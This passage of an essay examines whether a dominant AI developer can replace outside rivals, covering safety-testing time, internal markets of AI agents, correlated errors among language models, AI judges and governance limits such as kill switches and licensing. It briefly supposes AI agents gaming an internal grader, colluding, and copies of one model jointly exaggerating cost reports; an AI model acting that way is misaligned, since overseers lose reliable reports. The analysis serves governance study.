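Rivalry also makes it harder to correct errors, because checking takes time and a competitor may use that time to get ahead. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient. That same month, METR said it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

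Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles also ask assessors to give the company time to fix what they find before they publish. This delay is sensible for a security hole, which criminals could exploit once it is published, but a company that releases models quickly may have replaced the model by the time customers hear what was wrong.

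A developer without rivals could test its models for longer, because delay would cost it less. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, each month of testing halves that chance, and a flaw that reaches customers costs the developer $1 billion. The first month of testing saves $100 million on average, the second $50 million, the third $25 million, the fourth $12.5 million and the fifth $6.25 million. If competition makes each month of delay cost $40 million, the developer will stop after two months, with a 5% chance that the flaw remains. If a dominant developer loses only $10 million a month, it will test for four months, reducing the chance to 1.25%.

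But a dominant developer may also lose less from releasing a flawed model. Much of the $1,000 million loss might come from customers leaving for a competitor. If they cannot leave and the flaw would cost the dominant developer only $300 million, a third month of testing saves it $7.5 million. It will then stop after two months, as the developer with rivals did. The public would suffer the same harm in both cases, so a dominant developer will use its extra time well only if it counts harm that it does not pay for.

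Extra time also helps little with flaws that the developer's methods cannot detect. Suppose these flaws account for a quarter of the original 20% chance of a serious flaw. The chance is then 8.75% after two months and still 5.9% after four. An outsider whose different tests catch half of these flaws would lower the two-month figure to 6.25%, nearly as good as two more months of the developer's own testing.

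A monopolist can also rush without a rival. When Columbia flew, nobody else was operating anything like the space shuttle, but NASA had set itself a deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch a section of the International Space Station. It wanted to show the White House and Congress that it could keep a schedule. Managers handed out a screen saver that counted down to the date. The accident board concluded that the deadline pressure had affected decisions about the foam, because a serious investigation would have delayed later flights.

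## AI agents as internal rivals

Human teams are expensive to run side by side, and their members know which design the owner favours. AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, have no careers to protect, and a dominant developer could run thousands of them at once. It could make them compete for computing time, delete the ones that fail and copy the ones that succeed, without anybody losing a job. Whether this could replace external rivals depends largely on how much the agents differ, because thousands of agents that all approach problems the same way would offer no more variety than a single team.

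### Markets made of programs

Computer scientists had the idea long before language models existed. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compared animals in an ecosystem with programs in an imaginary market. Animals take what they need by force and people sometimes steal, but the rules of a computer system can make theft impossible. A program could own resources that no other program can touch and pay with currency that nobody can forge, so its net worth would roughly measure its success.

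Miller and Drexler also thought that markets could make larger jumps than biological evolution. A mutation that leaves an animal worse off usually dies out, even if it is a step towards something better, but an investor who is persuaded by a good argument can fund a project through several bad years.

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a working market of this kind, called Hayek. Its programs began as random code and had to copy a stack of coloured blocks. At each step they bid for the right to act. The highest bidder paid its bid to the previous winner and moved some blocks, then collected the next winner's bid and any reward for finishing the puzzle. Rich programs created altered copies of themselves, gave them starting money and took a share of their profits. The system deleted any program whose wealth fell below its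 starting money.

The Hayek system learned to copy almost any stack 200 blocks high, while other methods managed eight at most. It could also unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. But these results depended on strict rules about money and bidding. When Baum and Durdanovic allowed money to appear inside the system, the programs learned to collect it without solving the hard problems. In runs where lower bidders sometimes won the auction, the programs never solved a stack of more than six blocks.

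An owner who tops up a favourite team's budget is creating money in this sense. If headquarters gives agents credits for anything except results, the agents that attract those credits will multiply whether or not they solve any problems.

### An economy of language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt this kind of economy with language models. The agents all use the same model, whose weights never change, and differ only in their written instructions. One instruction describes when the agent should act, and another what it should do. Each agent also has some wealth and a bid that stays fixed after it enters.

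1. Every agent checks whether the current state of the task matches its condition for acting.
2. Among the agents that match, the one with the highest bid acts.
3. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent to act pays the system.
4. If the task produces a reward, the agent that has just acted receives it.
5. From time to time, every agent pays rent. The system removes bankrupt agents and adds altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of failed ones.

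Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. If the three act in that order and the answer is right, the planner pays 2 and receives 5, the executor pays 5 and receives 8, and the verifier pays 8 and receives 10. All three profit, although only the verifier receives the reward directly. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 8 and the others still gain 3 each. But a verifier that keeps buying bad work goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the executor for it. In this way, the loss moves back along the chain until it reaches the agent responsible.

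The system sets a new agent's bid slightly above the best competing bid, so the agent wins the first auction for which it qualifies. It does not have to persuade anyone to try it. This answers part of Hayek's objection to Lange, whose planning board had to approve a cheaper method before anyone could test it. A dominant developer could give every agent a small trial in this way, although it could not give every engineer a flagship training run.

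Bankruptcy is also automatic, so no manager has to admit a mistake or disappoint a colleague. This removes one common cause of soft budgets, but the owner can still change the program that decides which agents are bankrupt.

### What the economy achieved

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. The comparison column shows the strongest alternative they report for each, excluding versions of their own system.

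| Task | Average | Best run | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), with Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Questions about company filings | 52.5% | 65.0% | 50.0%, agents that debate |
| Scientific research questions | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% average and 5.0% best, agents that share experience |
| Chip design (energy use multiplied by delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | – | 43.1, one unrestricted agent |
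| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, an evolutionary coding program |

The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks. The agents began at 15.9% partly because the researchers limited each one to a single role and 64 to 256 tokens of output. Their best run beat the unrestricted agent by about five points, but their average was eight points below it. A developer that can test every run could keep the best one, but a fair comparison would give the single agent as many attempts. The 51.9% is an officially published score, which may come from slightly different conditions.

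The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on 20 questions about company filings, so one question is worth five points. Without the auction, the average score fell from 52.5% to 48.0%, which is less than one question. It fell to 33.5% when the system stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0% when it stopped adding corrected versions of failed ones. In this small test, trying new agents and keeping the good ones mattered much more than the auction. A developer might get most of the benefit without an internal market, by following a rule to try new agents regularly.

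The last two tasks provide stronger evidence, because a program measured how good each solution was. On chip design, the economy did 9% better than a single agent using the same model. For the hardest parts of the problem, the agents repeatedly chose an arrangement that a specialised design program had missed. Engineers already knew this arrangement worked well, so the agents had picked out a good existing idea rather than discovered a new one.

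Selection can also reduce variety. In one training run on scientific questions, descendants of a single agent were responsible for nine of the eleven successful tasks. This family had accumulated habits that helped in fields as different as cosmology and pharmacology, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations. But as one family takes over, the whole population becomes more likely to miss whatever that family overlooks.

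The most powerful agent did not always do best in the market. Qi and colleagues added an agent that could use all four research tools, while each of the others had one. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy, while several families of specialists kept growing.

### Where the reward comes from

The rewards in all of these markets came from outside. The mathematics problems had known answers, a simulator scored the chip designs, and the auctions only divided the money that came in. Miller and Drexler had imagined the same arrangement in 1988 as an ecosystem inside a box, with someone passing problems and rewards through a window.

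This outside income protects the economy from cheating. Suppose two agents collude by bidding 50 for each other's work. Their payments cancel, so together they earn nothing, and the rent eventually bankrupts them both. Qi and colleagues show that a coalition whose members lose money in dealings with the outside world will die out, however they trade among themselves, but that one that at least breaks even may survive or become a monopoly.

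But the protection is only as good as the reward. If headquarters pays 10 credits for every research report that its own AI grader accepts, a group of agents that has learned to write what the grader accepts will earn real outside income. It will grow rich, and its copies will displace agents that take longer because they check their results. This would happen even with the market working exactly as designed. Agents therefore need an outer test as much as companies do, and so would Patel's automated firm, run by copies of one chief executive.

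### How many opinions a hundred copies have

Copies of one model tend to make correlated errors, and statisticians can express how much this matters as an effective number of judges. If n judges each make errors with variance σ², and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

An average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number

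m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

When the average correlation between judges' errors, r, is zero, 100 judges count as 100 independent judges, but when r is 0.6 they count as about 1.7. For any positive r, adding more judges cannot raise the total above 1/r.

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Going from 100 judges to 10,000 barely raises the effective number of judges, whereas reducing r from 0.6 to 0.3 doubles it. A dominant developer with plenty of computing power can easily add more judges.

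The formula describes judges whose opinions are averaged. When agents search for something, one success may be enough, so what matters is how often they all fail together. The average correlation between pairs does not determine this. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If the three are fully independent, they all fail on one question in eight. If instead either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, with the four possible patterns equally likely, they all fail on one question in four. If either none or exactly two are wrong, again with four equally likely patterns, they never all fail.

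Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same question. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of questions, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% represents only 17 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few of those questions may have faulty answer keys. Still, a method that picks one of the 67 answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong.

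### Models from different developers

Models from different companies share mistakes, as copies of the same model do, so keeping several developers would not fully remedy the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Having the same developer raised this rate by only about two percentage points. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their developers and sizes differed, so progress may be making models more alike.

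*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven families, each family from a different company. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

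The three most correlated pairs on Kohli's panel all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number to 1.9. Kohli estimates that panels of people would score between 4.0 and 5.8 on such tasks. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer most people gave was treated as correct.

The effect is stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1.

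A second model from another company helps a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models that anyone can download. They used each model's internal activity to estimate what it took to be true. With one method, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with another method it was slightly higher.

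Simple arithmetic explains why the gain is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same one with probability

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

This is 9.8% when r is 0.36 and 8.2% when r is 0.26. If the other company's model is slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims, the figure rises to 9.5%. A developer choosing a model for a second opinion may therefore do better with a more accurate one than with a less similar one.

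These results weaken the case for external rivals, which rests partly on the idea that separate companies would notice different things. Their models often detect and miss the same things. If developers let AI make more of their decisions, four companies might make most of the same mistakes. A dominant developer that deliberately trained four different kinds of model could then have more variety than a market where every company trains on similar data.

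Rival companies can act differently even when their models give the same advice. For example, one company might try an unusual product because its founder insists on it. These tests do not measure that variety, and no comparison of models would. The tests also mostly use questions with fixed answers.

### Whether variety can be restored

Models often give similar answers even to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The models mostly described time as a river, and less often as a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, a model's own answers to the same request were usually very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also much alike, and two models from Alibaba produced the same motto word for word.

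Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think this evidence is weaker than it appears. The similarity score compares whole texts, so two answers to the same request score highly simply because they share a subject and a style. Pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, typically score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. Still, pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

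Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be faithfully copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of the ones they received. They don't dispute that models favour one idea. In their test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river.

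The simplest way to get more variety is to change the instructions, and Economy of Minds does only that. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative requests, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Changing the request more than tripled one measure of variety in the wording, but the evidence that it made the ideas more varied was weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

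Changing the instructions helped Kohli's judges even less. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness all left the effective number of independent judges at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. A thousand agents built on one model may therefore have few independent opinions, even if each has a different job description.

Training models differently should help more, but the evidence is indirect. On a leaderboard of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers about eight percentage points more often than other pairs. These studies compare models that companies had already built, which differ in many ways at once. None of them compared otherwise identical models trained on deliberately different data, which is the experiment a dominant developer would most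 need. Such a developer would have the resources to run it, although each additional model would use computing power that could have gone to the flagship model.

A developer could also give its agents different information. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, simulated companies that hire from a pool of 1,000 candidates using imperfect scores. The companies hired worse people when they all relied on one company's score than when each used its own, but they did best when they all used the average of the separate scores. A single owner can therefore match or beat a market if it collects everything separate companies would have learned. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that one owner would go to that expense.

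Sharing results can also end a search too early. In another of their simulations, people repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, everyone who sees those results abandons it. Separate groups that could not see one another's results identified the better option more often, for the same reason that four independent companies rarely all reject a good idea.

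AI agents can explore different options independently better than human teams can. Researchers in one company share results in casual conversation, but a developer can withhold a result from half of its agents for a month and then combine the records. It can also order some agents to test options that look worse. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users of a shared system would accept being assigned such options, since each wants the best one today. A developer that owns all the agents doesn't need anyone's agreement, but it has to keep paying for experiments that seem likely to fail.

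### Finding answers and judging them

Similarity among agents does the least harm where a computer can check the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of work by one agent. They proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. It did not matter whether thousands of the agents had failed in the same way, because one success was enough and a computer could check it.

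A month later, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis said that the time needed to decide whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central method ten days before OpenAI released its result. The two developers made largely the same discovery, so a single dominant developer could have made it too.

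People outside OpenAI took both results further. In November, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof that fluid speeds can become infinite without any outside force (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, 2026). AI also did much of the work on that proof. After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers found simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but that doesn't show whether a simpler one exists.

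The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is also disputed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did an enormous amount of work, but the idea of using that method came from outside the company. Neither result shows what a developer without rivals would do, because OpenAI and Anthropic were working on the same problems and each had reason to hurry.

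Most research decisions can't be checked mechanically, as a formal proof can. Suppose agents write 10,000 research proposals, of which 100 are good. An AI judge that accepts 90% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones would accept 90 good and 495 bad. The developer could add a second, equally accurate judge and keep only the proposals that both accept.

| Method | Good proposals kept | Bad proposals kept | Share that are good |
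| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect checker | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| One AI judge | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two independent judges | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two judges with r = 0.6 | 86 | 307 | 22% |

An independent second judge would remove 95% of the bad proposals that the first let through, while a correlated one would remove only 38%. Running ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many good proposals but would not change the last column.

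Current models have weaknesses that would make this worse. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and Hong reported in November 2026 that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Agents with that preference would tend to select proposals that resemble their existing output, even if they generated many unusual ones.

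Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to grade others' answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A dominant developer would probably use its flagship model as the judge. If an internal rival built a better model, the flagship would underrate that model on the questions where it was better. Anthropic's auditing game avoided this problem because its designers had planted the fault and knew the right answer.

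People could still check the proposals that the AI judges accept and throw out the bad ones. With two correlated judges, they would have to read 393 proposals instead of 10,000. Recovering good proposals that the judges rejected would be much harder. About 14 of them would be among the 9,607 rejections, so a person who read 100 rejections at random would have roughly a one in seven chance of finding one. If the judges tend to reject unfamiliar ideas, those 14 would include many of the most original proposals. An external rival with similar AI judges might reject the same proposals, but an engineer there who disagreed could try one without asking the dominant developer.

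## Arrangements that limit the owner's power

Rival teams, red teams and AI agents can find that a dominant developer is making a mistake, but the owner still decides how to respond. The owner could give up some of that power. Williamson doubted that a headquarters could keep a promise to intervene only when doing so would help, so the reliability of an owner's promise to stay out depends on how hard it is to break. The table lists five arrangements, starting with the easiest to reverse.

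| Arrangement | Who could undo it | Cost in coordination | Cost in security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published rules for sharing out computing time | Headquarters, in a day | The flagship gets fewer chips | Almost none |
| A separate board and budget for each unit | The owner, by replacing directors or waiting for the money to run out | Boards must agree on shared work | Small, if units share the same defences |
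| Outside shareholders in each unit | The owner, if it keeps most of the votes or buys the outsiders out | Units must trade on terms fair to both sets of shareholders | More people have a right to information |
| One base model, licensed to competing companies | The base model's developer, unless a law protects the licences | One design has to suit every licensee | Large if licensees hold copies, small if they rent access |
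| Full separation | The companies, by merging, if the authorities allow it | Each company trains its own models, and nobody can order a common pause | Each company needs its own defences |

### Rules, boards and budgets

A developer could publish a rule that 15% of its computing time goes to teams outside the flagship project, allocated by lottery among proposals that pass a safety review. The lottery would prevent headquarters from favouring ideas it already likes, and because the rule was public, everyone would notice if the developer broke it. The developer could still break it, however. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superhuman AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported that the team's share had never come close to 20%.

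A fixed share can also be too large. If a competitive flagship needs 80 of a developer's 100 units of computing power, as in the earlier example about Google, a rule that reserves 25 for other teams would leave too little to build it.

Giving a unit its own board and five years of funding in advance would protect it for longer. Money might not be enough, because a dominant developer could own most of the suitable chips, so the unit would need its own machines or guaranteed time on them. The owner could still replace the directors. Even a board with full legal authority can lose a dispute, as OpenAI's did when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The staff prevailed because another company was ready to hire them, an option that a rival team inside a dominant developer would not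 have.

### Paying each unit by the other's costs

A payment rule can reduce how much headquarters has to judge. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed paying a regulated monopoly according to the costs of identical companies elsewhere.

Suppose a developer has two units, North and South, that each answer 100 million customer requests a month at a running cost of $10 per request. Either could cut that cost to $5 by spending $250 million a month on engineering. If headquarters repays each unit's own costs, neither gains by cutting them. Under Shleifer's rule, headquarters instead pays each unit the other's running cost per request, plus the other's engineering spending. The table gives the monthly results in millions of dollars.

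| Who cuts costs | North's profit | South's profit | Headquarters pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| North only | 250 | −250 | 1,750 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |

North and South are each $250 million better off cutting their own costs, whatever the other does. Headquarters doesn't need to know how low costs could go, which answers part of Hayek's objection that a planner would have to examine everything a manager could have done.

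The units can defeat the rule by colluding. North's reported costs affect only South's pay, so North loses nothing by exaggerating them. If both units cut their running costs to $5 but report $8, each receives $1,050 million and spends $750 million. Headquarters then pays $2,100 million, more than it paid before either unit cut its costs. Auditors might catch this, and more units would make an agreement harder to keep. But units run by copies of one AI model might settle on the same exaggeration without discussing it.

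The rule also fails when the units do different work. If South's requests are harder and cost $3 more to answer no matter how well it works, South loses $300 million a month and North gains as much, though neither has done anything to deserve it. Shleifer's method can adjust for differences that the payer can observe, and he compared it to the American health programme Medicare, which pays hospitals a set price for each group of diagnoses. Nobody has a comparable price list for research teams testing different theories.

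An outside regulator could use the rule only on units with separate owners. If North and South had the same owner, North's revenue would equal South's costs and South's revenue would equal North's costs, so the owner would get back exactly what it spent and have no reason to spend less.

### Selling shares to outsiders

If the units were separate companies with outside shareholders, those shareholders could take a dispute between units to court. Judges don't settle disputes between divisions of a single company, but in many countries shareholders can sue directors who sacrifice their company's interests to please its largest owner.

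Selling shares in a unit, however, gives the developer less reason to let it compete with the flagship. In the earlier example of the replacement effect, a new product costs 50 to develop and earns 100, but takes 60 from the flagship. If the developer has sold 60% of the unit that launches it, its loss rises from 10 to 40, because it gets only 20 of the unit's profit of 50 while the flagship still loses 60. The outsiders gain 30. The arrangement therefore helps only if the outsiders can outvote the developer and don't own much of the flagship. An investment fund with equal stakes in both would also lose from the launch.

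Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes wide share ownership for a different reason. One or more AGI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The host government could still block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Investors everywhere would then have a reason to oppose a seizure, and rival countries might feel less need to race. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. In the single-company version, the host government could waive competition law and obstruct other developers.

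These protections limit what governments can do to the company but don't limit how it treats its own teams. All the shareholders would profit from the same flagship. Control could also stay with a few of them. Bostrom's example has share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. A founder with 1% of the shares, all in the top class, would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely spread. Even with several companies, the owners might not be rivals, since, as Bostrom notes, investors could protect themselves by buying shares in every likely winner.

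### One base model and many sellers

Another way to limit a single project is to restrict what it does. In their 2024 note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it might do only safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would have to give private companies access to models close to its best, and the companies would adapt these models and compete to sell them. In one version, more than five companies compete, and the project may build AI agents for its own research but may not sell anything to the public.

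The proposal would restore competition in products but leave the most expensive research with one decision-maker. The licensees would have their own owners, money and customers. They could find new uses for the model, undercut one another and advertise one another's faults, and an unhappy customer could switch to another licensee. But every product would have the base model's weaknesses, and an engineer with a better method of pre-training would still have to persuade the project to try it, just as Hayek's newcomer had to persuade Lange's board.

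The project could also squeeze its licensees' profits without cancelling any licences. If licensees charge customers $60 a month, pay the project $40 and have $15 in other costs, they make $5. Raising the fee to $45 would leave them with no profit. A law that guaranteed access would therefore have to control the fee as well.

Security concerns make it harder to keep licensees independent of the project. A licensee with its own copy of the model can keep selling if the project turns against it, but thieves could steal that copy too. Renting access to a model on the project's computers is safer, but the project can cut off the licensee's access.

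Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise: requiring a leading developer to sell other projects any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grew fourfold each year, buyers would be about 20 months behind. If automated research made it grow a hundredfold each year, they would be six months behind, though a six-month lag might then matter more than a 20-month lag does now. This would preserve more variety than licensing would, because buyers could do their own pre-training.

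Hadshar and Davidson list further limits on a single project, such as publishing its capabilities and risk analyses, staying out of political lobbying and media ownership, and keeping some distance from the government. But all of these depend on policy rather than on the need to survive competition. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan nearly robust enough, and they ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

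### Votes, keys and kill switches

The international project that Forethought outlined in 2026 would limit the owner's power partly by spreading its data centres across the nine founding countries, with half of the centres in the United States. The leaders of every founding member could shut them down. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

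Major decisions, including which company to hire and when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15%, so together they would just pass the two-thirds threshold. Outside investors could buy another 23%, but companies among them would not get a vote. If companies bought all 23% and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the threshold alone. The founders' separate consent would then be the only check on the United States.

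Bostrom describes a similar device in which data centres keep running only while they receive coded messages from enough countries. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could stop the data centres by staying silent, but five could not.

These designs would make it harder for one country to seize the project, but they would not protect unusual ideas. If two bodies must both approve a proposal and each independently approves half of the good ones, only a quarter get through. If each has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous project, the same rule cuts that chance to 1%, so it suits hazardous experiments. The draft treaty would also require members to get the project's approval before training a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, so a newcomer with a different method would need the incumbent's permission.

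A rival team needs the opposite voting rule, with a large majority required to close it. If three independent trustees each have a 50% chance of wanting to close a team, and closure must be unanimous, the team survives 87.5% of the time. The keyholders could also threaten to stop the flagship until headquarters gave the team its promised computing time, but headquarters might not believe they would respond so drastically to a modest breach.

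### Two engine makers and one buyer

A state project could instead hire two separate companies and divide its orders between them. The US Air Force did this with fighter engines in the 1980s. Pratt & Whitney had been the only supplier for the F-15 and F-16, and its F100 engine sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. Parts also wore out quickly. Pratt wanted to be paid for fixing the design, arguing that the engine met its contract.

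The Air Force obtained about $115 million for General Electric (GE) to develop an alternative to Pratt's engine, mainly to put pressure on Pratt. The pressure worked before GE had won an order. In December 1982, Pratt offered almost 2,300 engines at fixed prices, with the kind of warranties it had refused a few years earlier. The Air Force held a competition anyway, and in February 1984 it gave GE three quarters of the first batch. James Rodriguez, an Air Force colonel, lists the later orders in Defense Acquisition University's *Defense Acquisition Research Journal* (2025).

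| Fiscal year | GE engines | Pratt engines | Pratt's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 120 | 40 | 25% |
| 1986 | 184 | 159 | 46% |
| 1987 | 205 | 160 | 44% |
| 1988 | 147 | 181 | 55% |
| 1989 | 100 | 159 | 61% |
| 1990 | 39 | 70 | 64% |

Pratt won back orders by lowering its prices and treating its customer better. Its position in 1985 was less desperate than the table suggests, because it had 120 more engines to build under an earlier contract.

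The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in its *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) that splitting the order initially cost more than giving all of it to either company. It still considered the split reasonable because the Air Force expected later savings, more helpful contractors and protection against a halt in production.

Estimates of the later savings differ. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007) cites Air Force records showing savings over the first four years of nearly 30% on buying engines, 16% on supporting them and 21% over their whole life, compared with the programme's original estimate. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) compared prices in this contest and a second one over a Navy engine with what a single supplier would probably have charged as it gained experience. It found savings of 11% to 18% on purchases.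 The second method is more convincing, because an original estimate may have been too high. Rodriguez finds it hard to confirm the Air Force's forecast of $3 billion in savings over 20 years.

It is also unclear whether competition made the engines better. The new engines were more reliable than the old F100 but, according to Woolsey and colleagues, no more reliable than two engines of the same period that had not faced the same competition. Testing methods had also improved in the meantime. In *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, Camm and Glennan (1993) attribute the programmes' success partly to modest technical risk, because both companies were altering existing engines. The best-supported benefit is that contractors became more responsive and accepted fixed prices and warranties.

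The same two companies were central to a later dispute over the F-35 fighter. Congress wanted a second engine, from GE and Rolls-Royce, to compete with Pratt's. Three official studies estimated how much competition would have to save to repay its cost. Sullivan estimated 10.3% to 12.3%. The Pentagon's cost analysts estimated 25%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009). Woolsey and colleagues estimated 40% if the companies competed only for purchases, or 18% if they also competed for support.

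Much of the disagreement was about whether to count extra support costs. Sullivan assumed that supporting two kinds of engine would cost no more than supporting one. Woolsey and colleagues thought it would add $4.6 billion, more than half of the $8.8 billion they estimated a second engine would cost in total. That total had a present value of $5.1 billion, which would have to be recovered through savings on about $13 billion of purchases, or on $29 billion of purchases and support together. Past competitions had saved at most 18% on purchases, so on their figures a second engine would pay for itself only if support costs fell by as much, and they had no historical evidence on support savings.

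From 2007 the Pentagon tried to stop paying for the F-35's second engine, but Congress kept restoring the money. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* records that the engine's makers gave up in December 2011. Pratt's engine later struggled with the F-35's growing need for cooling. Rodriguez reports that auditors expect this to add $38 billion to the aircraft's lifetime costs. Nobody knows whether the cancelled engine would have done better, but Pentagon analysts had expected it to need fewer changes to produce more thrust.

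The Air Force is now paying both companies to develop engines for its next fighter. Each contract could reach $3.5 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force moves forward with next-gen engine work* (2025). The Air Force has requested nearly $514 million for fiscal 2027 to continue both prototypes, according to Defense Daily's *NGAP Contenders Complete Assembly Readiness Reviews For Prototype Engines*. Despite the competition, Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the prototype phase will end in 2031, about three years late.

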